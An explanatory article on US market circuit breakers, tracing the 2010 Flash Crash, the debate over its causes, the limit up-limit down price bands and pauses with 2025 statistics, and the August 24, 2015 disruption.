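# Market circuit breakers and trading halts after the 2010 Flash Crash and the Knight Capital failure

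## Automated stock trading and three ways people can control it

A stock market circuit breaker is any rule that stops or restricts trading when prices move by a set amount. US exchanges adopted their first ones after the crash of October 1987, when much of the trading still passed through people on an exchange floor. Programs now do nearly all of that work, and two failures showed how badly they can go wrong. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell more than five percent in minutes and recovered almost as fast. In August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital's own software flooded the market with orders that nobody at the firm had intended. In the same years, regulators and exchanges put price bands around single stocks, revised the halts that stop the whole market and tightened the controls on trading firms. These safeguards all act on orders, so it helps to know first what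 an order is and where it goes.

### How an order reaches the market

An exchange keeps an order book for every stock it trades, which lists the bids to buy and offers to sell that no one has yet accepted. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is called the spread. A computer called the matching engine processes each new order as soon as it arrives and fills the earliest first when several have the same price, as Aldridge explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

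An investor who places a limit order sets the worst price they will accept, and the order waits in the order book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order has no price limit and trades at the best price available. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gives an example in its investor bulletin *Understanding Order Types*: an investor sends a market order for 1,000 shares when the stock is offered at $3.00, buys 500 at that price, and pays more for the other 500 because no more shares are offered at $3.00. The market didn't have enough liquidity, the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Large market orders cause many sudden price jumps when few orders are waiting in the book. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) studied price moves that took only milliseconds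 and found that a single market order caused the largest part of the change in at least 60 percent of them. Fewer than 40 percent of the jumps had fully reversed after the next hundred trades.

A stop-loss order becomes a market order to sell when the price falls to a level the investor has chosen. Someone who owns a stock trading at $20 and sets a stop at $18 may therefore get less than $18. If other sellers have already used up the bids near that price, the sale may go through at $16, or at $10. It may also push the price down to the next investor's stop, so stops that make sense for each investor can together make the fall worse. The staffs of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, raised the possibility of such a chain reaction in their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Investors can avoid the worst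 prices with a stop-limit order, which adds a minimum price, but then they may not sell at all.

The other side of these orders is often a market maker, a firm that quotes both a buying and a selling price and earns the spread between them. Exchanges register some market makers and require them to quote both prices continuously, but in 2010 the rules generally set no limit on how far those quotes could be from the market price. A market maker that wanted to withdraw could bid one cent a share and still comply. Traders call such a bid a stub quote.

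By the late 2000s, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, had taken over market making on most venues. Studies in Aldridge's survey attribute narrower spreads and more informative quotes to algorithmic trading. The CFTC and SEC staff wrote that one such firm could make more than a million trades a day, and cited estimates that high-frequency trading made up half of US share volume or more. Some of these firms had no duty to keep quoting in a falling market. The staff also noted a tension within the firms, because every check and filter in a trading program slows it down.

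Faster traders profit because of how the order book works. When news changes what a stock is worth, every existing quote for it becomes stale. The market maker's program sends a cancellation, rival programs send orders to trade at the old price, and the matching engine processes whichever message arrives first. Aldridge, following the economist Eric Budish and colleagues, treats this as a prisoner's dilemma: each firm buys faster equipment because it would otherwise lose to firms that did, and competition then wipes out the gains. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) recounts that Aquilina and colleagues measured these races on the London Stock Exchange and found about one a minute in each stock of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. In these races, several firms react to the same news within microseconds (millionths of a second). The races account for a substantial share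 of trading volume.

### One stock, many markets

The same stock trades in many places at once. In June 2026 the SEC counted 17 operating stock exchanges in its proposal *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). There were eight in 2005, when Nasdaq was not yet legally an exchange. The Texas Stock Exchange (2026) announced its full opening in July. Since the end of 2024, more than half of all volume has regularly traded off exchanges, on private venues or inside firms that fill orders themselves. Each stock still has one primary listing exchange, which reopens trading in it after a halt. Brokers' programs split large orders into small ones and spread them across the venues.

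Data processors collect quotes from the exchanges and publish the best bid and offer in the country. Since the mid-2000s, the SEC's trade-through rule has required venues to have procedures to avoid filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is openly and immediately offering. The published quote always lags a little. *Engineered Simultaneity* cites a sample from 2015 and 2016 in which it reached users about 1,128 microseconds after the event, while firms with direct feeds from the exchanges received the same information within tens of microseconds. The delay has shrunk since then, but a safeguard that relies on the public feed still uses older prices than the fastest traders have.

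Stocks also have close substitutes elsewhere. An index future is a contract on the later value of a share index. The most important one here is the E-mini, which tracks the Standard and Poor's 500 index and trades on the Chicago exchange CME. An exchange-traded fund is a fund whose shares trade like a stock, and many of these funds hold the stocks in an index. The 500 stocks, a fund that holds them and the E-mini are all claims on nearly the same thing, so when one becomes cheaper than the others, programs buy it and sell the others until the gap closes. Heavy selling of the E-mini in Chicago can therefore lead to selling of single stocks in New York almost at once. Halting trading in one stock does not relieve the selling pressure on the E-mini, and different regulators oversee the two markets.

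### How long a program takes and how long a person takes

In 2010, some exchanges answered orders in under a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). For the first quarter of 2026, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) reports a median delay of 34 microseconds (millionths of a second) at the order gateway of its main exchange and 20 at its Texas one, on the faster of two connection types. One message in a thousand on the main exchange took nearly five milliseconds or longer. Trading firms' own systems can be faster. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, measured a working system that updates its copy of an order book in about one microsecond.

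A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, which is as long as about 7,000 delays of 34 microseconds. Responding to a trading problem takes longer, because someone first has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and decide what to do.

Many market events end before a person could notice them. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* cites a count of 18,520 "mini flash crashes" between 2006 and 2011, sharp moves in one stock that often lasted only milliseconds. The volume of messages also makes trading hard for people to monitor. NYSE's president, Lynn Martin, said the exchange handled 1.2 trillion order messages on its peak day in April 2025, against about 350 billion on a volatile day four years before, as Roytburg reported in *AI trading is flooding Wall Street* (2025). That peak averages about 51 million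 messages a second over a regular session of six and a half hours. Martin said that people could not monitor this and that NYSE uses AI to do it. By the end of November 2026, the exchange had passed a trillion messages in a day for the third time, according to Basar (2026), in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*. Trading hours are also set to grow. Graham (2026), in *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday*, reported that NYSE, Nasdaq and three other exchange operators plan to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on December 6.

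Finding out why a price is falling takes far longer than noticing the fall. On a screen, a fall caused by bad news looks much like one caused by a large seller or a broken program, and telling them apart requires comparing the orders of many firms across many venues. Twelve days after the Flash Crash, CFTC and SEC staff were still working from hypotheses and could not completely rule out a typing error or hacking. With their existing tools, they often needed weeks to compile the data that would identify large traders.

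People can decide more quickly when the question is narrow. In 2010, NYSE had a mechanism that switched a stock from automatic to manual trading after a sharp move, such as 40 cents on a $20 share. A market maker then set the price at which automatic trading resumed, often within a fraction of a second, though this could take a minute or more in a volatile market. Wider questions involved more people, so when bad trades had spread across several exchanges, their officials generally held a conference call. People could still act during a slide that lasted several minutes, but not during a jump that lasted a few milliseconds.

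### Override, automatic limit and rule-making control

Market circuit breakers are named after electrical ones, and a house can illustrate the three ways people control automated trading. People can intervene directly, as when someone smells burning and switches off the oven. They can install a safeguard that acts automatically, such as a breaker that cuts the current when no one is nearby. They can also change the rules, as when officials rewrite the wiring code after a run of fires to change which breakers new houses must have.

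An *override* is a person's decision, during or after a market event, to stop, change or reverse what an automated system does. For example, an exchange officer can review a trade that went through at an absurd price and declare it void.

An *automatic limit* is a rule that people set in advance and machines carry out without a further human decision. The CFTC and SEC staff describe one at BATS, then a large electronic exchange. Its system cancelled any part of a market order that would have traded more than 50 cents or 5 percent, whichever was greater, beyond the best national quote when the order arrived. If the best offer was $20, a market order to buy could trade at no more than $21.

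*Rule-making control* is the power of authorities to change the rules under which automated systems operate. It takes months or years to exercise, but it affects every program in the market. The trade-through rule, for example, sped up automation. An earlier rule had required brokers to try for a better price on a trading floor even if the floor took 10 to 20 seconds to respond. The SEC's 2005 version protected only quotes that a computer could reach immediately, and the exchanges all built electronic systems to compete. NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1 percent in 2005 to 25.1 percent in 2009. In June 2026, after two public roundtables the year before, the SEC proposed abolishing the rule, arguing that fast connections between venues had made it unnecessary. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported in October that proposed changes to Regulation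 NMS, which includes the rule, could come in early 2027.

Real safeguards often combine these kinds of control. In NYSE's manual mode, a program stopped automatic trading and a person restarted it, so a single label would leave out part of how it worked. It is more useful to ask four questions about each safeguard: who or what decides to stop, when the decision is made (before a trade, during a fall or afterwards), what information it is based on, and what it changes (the path of the price, the faulty program, or the use of automation itself).

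BATS's software capped the price of an order before it traded, using only the order and the best quote. It did not stop the program that had sent the order. An officer who voids a trade does so afterwards and can consider the day's news, a system fault or the state of the wider market. Voiding removes the trade from the record, but the program that placed it may still be sending orders.

The central question is whether the safeguards of the US stock market show that people can still override fast automated systems, or only that people can limit the damage these systems do. A halt alone does little to answer this question, because it can happen on time without anyone deciding to stop trading.

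## The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The Flash Crash lasted a little over half an hour and had two stages. From 2:32 p.m. Eastern time the whole market fell, led by the E-mini futures contract in Chicago. The E-mini turned upward just after 2:45, when a circuit breaker at the futures exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. Many individual stocks and funds kept falling for minutes after that, and some traded at one cent. In the stock market, the market-wide halt was not triggered, and the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading only on its own venue.

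### From 2:32 to 2:45

By May 6, investors had grown more worried about European government debt. They were moving money into safer assets, and insurance against a Greek default had become more expensive. CFTC and SEC staff described the day's losses up to 2:30 p.m. as significant but not extraordinary.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was a hedge that would offset part of the company's losses if the shares it held fell further. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) identify the company as Waddell & Reed in *The Flash Crash*. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, it was a traditional investor from Kansas that had made similar trades for decades.

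The regulators' staffs published their final report on September 30, 2010. Another paper titled *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account of the sale at length. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. The company had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. If 50,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be 4,500.

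This formula is based on the assumption that the market can absorb more when trading is heavy. But volume also rises when a few firms trade the same contracts among themselves several times, and in that case a seller can't infer from volume how many buyers want to keep what they buy. During the crash and recovery, E-mini volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier rate.

At first, investors who wanted to hold the contracts and high-frequency traders bought what the program sold. Arbitrage firms also bought the E-mini as it became cheap and sold the 500 stocks or SPY, a heavily traded fund that holds them. Their trades spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

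Shortly before 2:42 the fall steepened, and the E-mini lost nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes. High-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought, mostly to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the joint report's finding that these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49 percent of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those seconds. The program's formula counted all 27,000 contracts as volume.

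The value of bids waiting in the E-mini order book had fallen from about $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and still had 40,000 to sell, worth roughly 38 times as much as all the remaining bids.

### The five-second pause

The Chicago exchange had a safeguard called stop logic against chains of stop-loss orders. When a falling price triggers stop orders, the matching engine checks how far those orders would push the price. If the move would exceed a set distance, the engine stops matching orders for a few seconds. For the E-mini, the exchange had set the distance at 6 index points, about half a percent, and the pause at five seconds during regular trading hours.

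Craig Donohue, then chief executive of CME Group, which owns the exchange, described to the regulators' advisory committee how this worked on May 6 (*Statement of Craig S. Donohue*, 2010). At 2:45:27 the E-mini was trading just under 1,070, and sales by several firms took it to 1,062. A stop order to sell 150 contracts then pushed the price to 1,060.25, which triggered more stops and took it to 1,059. Another stop order for 150 contracts drove it to 1,056, where there were still more stops. That was 6 points below 1,062, and at 2:45:28 the matching engine stopped.

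Those last 6 points took five milliseconds and about 400 contracts, worth some $21 million. No person could have reacted in that time. The exchange's stop logic halted trading automatically, as it had several times in the E-mini during the financial crisis in the fall of 2008.

During the pause, traders could enter limit orders and change or cancel existing orders, but they could not send new market orders. Buyers could therefore place bids without sellers taking them immediately, and the order book had time to fill. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 at 1,056.75. Three minutes later, the E-mini was at 1,097.

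The fund company's program kept selling throughout this recovery and finished at about 2:51. It had sold about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 at more than 7,000 a minute afterwards, while the price was rising. The program used the same formula before and after the pause, but there were more buyers afterwards.

The reason buyers came back is less certain. Kirilenko and colleagues credit the pause and recommend more like it. They argue that in continuous trading a fast firm gains by selling ahead of everyone else, whereas a pause followed by a coordinated reopening makes traders bring their orders to the market together. Aldrich and colleagues are not sure that the pause was enough. They found that reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed with growing delays from about the time the steep fall began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the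 reports were labeled late, and the recovery started right afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned when they could tell which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and allow that the pause may have been needed before the data could be corrected.

SPY turned upward at almost the same moment as the E-mini, although no exchange had paused SPY. Arbitrage between the two could explain this, as could a common cause such as the data feed. The evidence still favors the E-mini pause as the cause of the recovery, because it came just before prices turned and directly addressed the lack of bids. But with only one crash, there is no way to test whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

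### Trades at one cent

While the E-mini recovered, the prices of some securities collapsed. About 86 percent of securities stayed less than 10 percent below their 2:40 prices, but the other 14 percent fell further than the market, and some lost nearly all their value. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

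The large consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent less than two minutes later, and at $39.51 by 2:50. The price collapsed because the ordinary bids for its shares had run out, not because anything had happened to the company. The next sell orders traded against market makers' one-cent stub quotes. The same thing happened in the other direction with Apple, whose shares briefly traded at almost $100,000.

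Many of the sell orders were small investors' stop-loss orders, which the falling prices had triggered. Exchange-traded funds made up about 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more. CFTC and SEC staff suspected that the firms that normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its stocks had cut back their trading because they could not hedge while the prices of those stocks were unreliable.

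By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had been before the drop, and most stocks had returned to normal prices. That evening the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price.

### Why the stock market's own safeguards did not stop the fall

The United States had a trading halt for the whole stock market, but the Flash Crash did not trigger it. In 2010 the halt depended on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and its lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall. The Dow's loss on May 6 was just short of that. Donohue pointed out that the threshold at that time of day was 20 percent, so a slightly deeper fall would not have stopped trading either. The rule depended on the size of the day's loss and the time of day, not on how fast prices were falling.

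The NYSE also had a mechanism that switched a single stock from automatic to manual trading after a sharp price move. The exchange called the prices that triggered it liquidity replenishment points. They applied only on the NYSE, so other venues could keep trading the stock at full speed.

In their preliminary report of May 18, CFTC and SEC staff gave two accounts of how these slow-down points affected the crash, and did not choose between them. The slow-down points may have made the crash worse, because brokers' programs set to trade immediately sent orders past the NYSE to venues with fewer bids, and the market lost the bids waiting on the NYSE when they were needed. Or they may have helped, because the pause let new buyers gather on the NYSE and absorb some of the selling.

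Donohue favored the first and supported it with three large stocks.

| Stock | NYSE slowed trading at | Lowest trade at | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | 2:47:15 | $39.37 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | 2:45:47 | $67.98 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | 2:47:54 | $0.01 |

Donohue told the committee that all three stocks kept declining after the NYSE slowed them, probably because orders had moved to other venues. The times in his statement fit this account for Procter & Gamble and Accenture, which reached their lows 83 and 104 seconds after the slow-down, but not for 3M, which reached its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed it. Even for the first two stocks, the order of events does not prove that rerouted orders caused the fall. Donohue also had an interest in the matter, because he headed a futures exchange that was presenting its own safeguard as the model for the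 stock market.

The slow-down points cannot directly explain most of the worst falls, because most of the securities that collapsed were exchange-traded funds, and almost all such funds had their primary listing on NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange. In the minutes before 2:40, two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca under a "self-help" rule, which allows this when another exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. The staffs considered whether this had cut the funds off from their main source of bids, but in May they had no answer.

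### The dispute over causes

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists three documents from the official inquiry: the preliminary findings of May 2010, the final joint report of that September, and an advisory committee's recommendations of February 2011. The joint report traces the crash to a large automated sale in a market that was already volatile and short of bids. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit", but in *Crash Cart* (2010) he also described the markets as going into shock when the sale's 75,000 contracts arrived. The investigators' timeline is hard to dispute because they had records of who traded what and when, but those records cannot show whether prices would have crashed without the sale.

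CME Group objected a day after the joint report came out, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and that the fund company accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. More than half of the company's selling came while prices rose. The company had defended itself similarly in May. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes its statement that the E-mini had rallied during its trade, "suggesting it was not causing the price movement".

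These figures are more consistent with the joint report than they seem. High-frequency traders accounted for about half of the volume in the worst seconds, but they sold about as much as they bought. The fund company only sold, and others had to hold every contract it sold, so its share of the net selling was larger than its share of the volume. The first half of its sale could still have contributed to the crash even though prices rose during the second half, because when there are few bids, prices may fall sharply under an order that the market can absorb easily a few minutes later.

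Kyle and Obizhaeva, in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, give a more general reason why a seemingly small sale can do so much damage. They measure sales against each market's pace of trading instead of clock time. By this measure, the imbalances behind five crashes, including those of 1929, 1987 and 2010, were far outside the ordinary range. The comparison shows that the fund company's sale was large enough to contribute to the crash, but not that it was the only cause.

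Many people blamed high-frequency trading. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. According to Kirilenko's slides for the paper, 16 of the 15,422 traders active on the day of the crash were high-frequency traders. These 16 traded that day much as they had on the previous three, which makes it unlikely that they started the crash.

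High-frequency traders made the crash worse. When only the last hundred or so contracts remained at the best bid, they were much more likely than ordinary market makers to sell into them and so move the price down a step, leaving slower sellers to accept the lower price. This does little harm in a calm market, where it speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds, but it uses up the remaining bids faster when the market is already falling. Kirilenko and colleagues think this selling also makes market making more expensive, so market makers hold fewer contracts and can buy less when a large seller arrives. They could not measure that cost because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after their first results came out. The joint report based part of its account of how the crash began on an early version of their paper, so its agreement with the paper is not independent confirmation.

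The E-mini records cover only one market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, looked for the cause in the links between markets. Arbitrage normally lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York. If it breaks down, the seller has to find all the buyers in Chicago. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices of the same stock on different venues drifted apart just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first also crashed first. At the widest gap, sellers were offering the E-mini for over one percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY, although both track the same index.

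This makes the fund company look more like a victim. Menkveld and Yueshen used its trading records to estimate that the breakdown cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2 to 6 percent of the value of the sale. A person watching both prices could have moved the selling to SPY or waited, but the program traded without regard to either price. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence on causes only "suggestive". The breakdown came before the crash, but the same early selling could have both frightened off the arbitrage firms and pushed prices down. Aldrich and colleagues add that the order-book data, sampled every 25 milliseconds, are too coarse to establish what came first in such a fast market.

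In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading, to mislead others. They alleged that he had filled the sell side of the E-mini order book with large orders a few steps away from the current price, so that other traders would expect more selling than there really was. CME Group had missed this, and in June 2010 Donohue had told regulators that a review of more than three million messages had so far found no evidence of improper or illegal trading.

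Aldrich and colleagues rebuilt the E-mini order book, ten price levels deep on each side, to test the accusation against Sarao. In the hour before the crash, sell orders built up only at prices far from the market, which fits the alleged spoofing. But on the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the book had almost no effect on later prices. They conclude that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that nobody could have foreseen that they would. They cannot rule out that some trading program reacted to the deep orders and left the market, because the firms have never published their code. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, which established that the orders were deceptive but not how they affected prices on May 6.

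Aldrich and colleagues support the joint report's account. In their simulation, a large sale of this kind in a market short of bids is enough to produce a flash crash, and the risk grows with the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower investors who trade on a company's value. The simulation shows that this explanation can work, but others may too. The joint report's account remains the best supported, and high-frequency trading and broken arbitrage probably made the fall so steep.

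The SEC approved the first trading pauses for single stocks on June 10, 2010, five weeks after the crash and more than three months before the joint report on its causes.

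## Price bands and pauses for single stocks

The SEC (2010) approved stopgap rules on June 10 that required exchanges to pause trading in certain stocks when the price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes. Almost three years later, the exchanges began to replace these rules with limit up-limit down (LULD), which keeps each stock's trades within moving price bands and pauses trading if the stock stays at a band. The bands prevent most of the extreme trades that the earlier rules only reacted to. But they depend on a correct recent price, and they have failed on days when there was none.

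### What was wrong with the stopgap

According to the SEC at the end of June 2010, the stopgap at first covered only S&P 500 stocks, and each pause lasted five minutes. Most of the securities that had collapsed in May were exchange-traded funds, which the rule left out. In September the SEC extended the rule to certain exchange-traded funds and to stocks in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies.

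Even with wider coverage, a pause could begin only after a trade at a bad price, which was the main flaw. If a stock was trading at $25, somebody had to sell at $22.50 or buy at $27.50 before trading stopped. The pause protected later investors but not the one whose trade triggered it.

One mistaken trade could also stop trading in a healthy company's stock. The first pause under the rule, on June 16, 2010, came after erroneous trades made shares of the Washington Post Company appear to double in price. The pause could not undo those trades, so the exchange had to cancel them afterwards.

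In April 2011 the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, filed a plan to prevent such trades. The SEC approved it on May 31, 2012, in *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving, on a Pilot Basis* (2012). The plan started on April 8, 2013, and the SEC made it permanent on April 11, 2019.

The plan combines price bands with trading pauses because prices move sharply for different reasons. A typing error or a brief shortage of bids can produce a price far from what investors think a stock is worth, and the bands block trades at such prices. But a company's value can also fall by 30 percent on bad news, and bands alone would then hold its shares at a price no buyer would pay. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Third Amendment* describes the pauses as a way to accommodate these "more fundamental price moves".

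### How the bands follow the price

During regular trading hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern time, two data processors calculate the bands. For each stock, they average the prices of all eligible trades in the last five minutes to get a reference price, then add and subtract a set percentage to get the upper and lower bands. The current rules are in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

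The processor recalculates the average continuously but changes the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent. Each new reference price stays in effect for at least 30 seconds. The bands may therefore stay the same for a long time in a calm market.

The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its closing price the day before. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, and exchange-traded funds that trade more than $2 million a day on average. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else, including all leveraged funds, which aim to multiply the daily return of an index.

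| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

The percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less. For a leveraged fund, the processor multiplies the percentage by the fund's leverage, so a fund that triples its index's return gets bands three times as wide.

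Every venue, including private venues and firms that fill orders themselves, must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands. This corrects a weakness of 2010, when the NYSE slowed trading on its own exchange but orders could still go to other venues. The primary listing exchange's opening, reopening and closing auctions are exempt because the right auction price may be far from the last trade price.

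During the Flash Crash, Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in less than two minutes. With a reference price of about $40 and a 5 percent band, no venue could have executed a trade in its shares below about $38 until the reference price moved. The stop-loss orders would have waited at the band instead of trading against one-cent stub quotes.

A slower fall may not trigger a pause. If a stock falls steadily and its trades are evenly spread, its average price over the last five minutes equals its price two and a half minutes ago. A Tier 1 stock therefore reaches its lower band only if it has lost about 5 percent in that time, or 2 percent a minute. Because the reference price can lag the average by up to 1 percent, the threshold may be closer to 1.6 percent a minute. A stock that loses 1 percent of its starting price every minute for 20 minutes loses a fifth of its value without reaching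 the band.

The E-mini's steepest fall on May 6, 2010, was nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes, or about 1.4 percent a minute. Large stocks that fell at the same pace would probably have stayed within their bands. LULD would have prevented the one-cent trades, but it would have done much less to limit the overall market decline.

### From a falling price to a pause

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25.00. The bands are 5%, or $1.25, below and above that price, at $23.75 and $26.25. The table shows what happens to such a stock during a sudden fall, using invented times. An "automatic" step is one the rules require without discretion, even if they assign it to an exchange.

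| Time | What happens | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| Years earlier | The exchanges propose a 5 percent band and the SEC approves it | Human |
| 11:00:00 | The processor publishes bands of $23.75 and $26.25 | Automatic |
| 11:00:20 | A large sale uses up every bid down to $23.75 | Human or program, depending on the seller |
| 11:00:20 | Venues refuse to fill the rest at a lower price, and it waits as an offer at $23.75 | Automatic |
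| 11:00:20 | The best offer now equals the lower band, so the processor announces a limit state and freezes the bands | Automatic |
| 11:00:20 to 11:00:35 | Buyers can take the offers at $23.75, and sellers can cancel them | Human or program |
| 11:00:35 | Offers remain at $23.75, so the primary listing exchange declares a trading pause | Automatic |
| 11:00:35 to 11:05:35 | Nobody can trade, but traders can enter and cancel orders | Human or program |
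| 11:05:35 | The primary listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction | Mostly automatic |

A limit state begins when the best offer is at the lower band or the best bid is at the upper band. It briefly tests whether anyone will trade at that price. In this example, it ends without a pause only if traders buy or withdraw every share offered at the lower band of $23.75 within 15 seconds. The processor then calculates new bands from the last five minutes of trades. If those trades average $24.40, the new bands are $23.18 and $25.62, so the price can fall a little further.

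If offers remain after 15 seconds, the primary listing exchange must declare a five-minute pause. No official has to decide first whether the fall looks wrong, which would be hard to do in 15 seconds. During the pause, people can look for news, check their own programs and decide whether to bid.

The reopening auction gathers the waiting orders and matches as many as possible at one price. If that price is $23.20, it becomes the new reference price, and the bands move to $22.04 and $24.36. On the NYSE, a market maker on the floor can set the reopening price by hand. If a pause is still in force in the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange goes straight to its closing auction.

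The ordinary pause is automatic, but the plan leaves one kind to the judgment of the primary listing exchange. The exchange may declare this pause if trading looks abnormal during a straddle state, when one side of the best quote is outside the bands and the other is inside. With bands of $23.75 and $26.25, a stock would be in a straddle state if the best bid were $23.50 and the best offer $26.00. Nobody can sell to that bid because it is below the lower band, but no limit state begins because the offer is not resting on a band.

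Most straddle states are harmless. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted more than a million in 2025 and attributed them mainly to wide quotes early in the day, which narrow as trading picks up.

### Limit states and pauses in 2025

Most limit states end without a pause. The committee, in which each exchange and FINRA has one representative, compares the last two full years:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
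|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% | −0.6 points |

In 2025 there were on average 389 limit states and 43 pauses per trading day. The first 15 minutes make up less than 4 percent of the trading day but had 17 percent of the pauses. Prices are still adjusting to overnight news then, and quotes are wider.

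Pauses rarely affect the largest companies. The roughly one thousand company stocks in Tier 1 together averaged less than one pause every two days. About 65 percent of pauses were in Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more, which made up 41 percent of all securities. Very cheap stocks had the most pauses relative to their number. Based on the committee's daily averages, a stock below 75 cents was nearly four times as likely to pause on a given day as a Tier 2 stock priced at $3 or more.

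The pauses were even more concentrated by day than by type of stock. The committee sorts each trading day of each security by how much the security's quotes moved per second. For the smaller company stocks in Tier 2, the most volatile days made up only 3.5 percent of trading days. Multiplying the number of those days by their average number of pauses gives about 9,500, or almost nine-tenths of all LULD pauses in 2025.

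The reason for the rise is less clear. The exchanges made no substantive change to the plan in 2025. Average quote volatility increased by 17 to 22 percent in most categories, which would fit a rise in limit states, but it fell by 1 percent in Tier 2 company stocks. Those stocks still had about 35 percent more limit states in the middle of the day. On their most volatile days, the average number of pauses per stock rose from 0.117 to 0.189, although there were fewer such days. Something other than average volatility must have contributed.

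Exchange-traded funds also reached their bands more often. In the middle of the day, limit states in Tier 1 funds rose from an average of 0.4 a day to 6.4, while pauses in these funds rose only from 0.1 to 0.3. In nearly all of these limit states, traders moved the price off the band before the 15 seconds had passed.

The committee sees no need to adjust the bands, but its members run the plan they are judging. It reports how often the rules took effect but does not test how prices would have moved without them. Annual totals also obscure the most important days, because a safeguard can work well in thousands of small stocks and still fail when hundreds of securities need it at once.

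### August 24, 2015

On Monday, August 24, 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the US stock market opened about 5 percent lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds, about 30 times the daily average in 2025. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds.

The trouble began at 9:30 a.m., when NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, automatically opened trading in the many funds that had their primary listing there. Many of the stocks these funds held were listed on the NYSE, where market makers were still setting opening prices by hand. Firms that normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its stocks could not calculate that value, so they bid very low or not at all. Some broad funds lost about a third of their price within minutes, although their stocks had fallen far less.

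The pauses then slowed the recovery. While a fund was paused, nobody could buy it, even if it was obviously too cheap. The reopening auction could move the price only a short distance, so it often left many market orders unfilled. Those orders made the price swing as soon as normal trading resumed. A fund that reopened far below the value of its stocks could rise to its upper band within moments and pause again. The firms that might have corrected the price also risked buying a fund and then being unable to sell it for five minutes.

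The way the first reference price of the day was set made this worse. When a stock or fund opened without a trade, that price was the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. The midpoint works when the two are close together, but if a fund that had closed at $25 opened with a bid of $10 and an offer of $26, its reference price would have been $18, and the bands would have blocked trades near its real value. In April 2016 the SEC approved a change, and the processor now uses the previous day's closing price as the first reference price in such cases.

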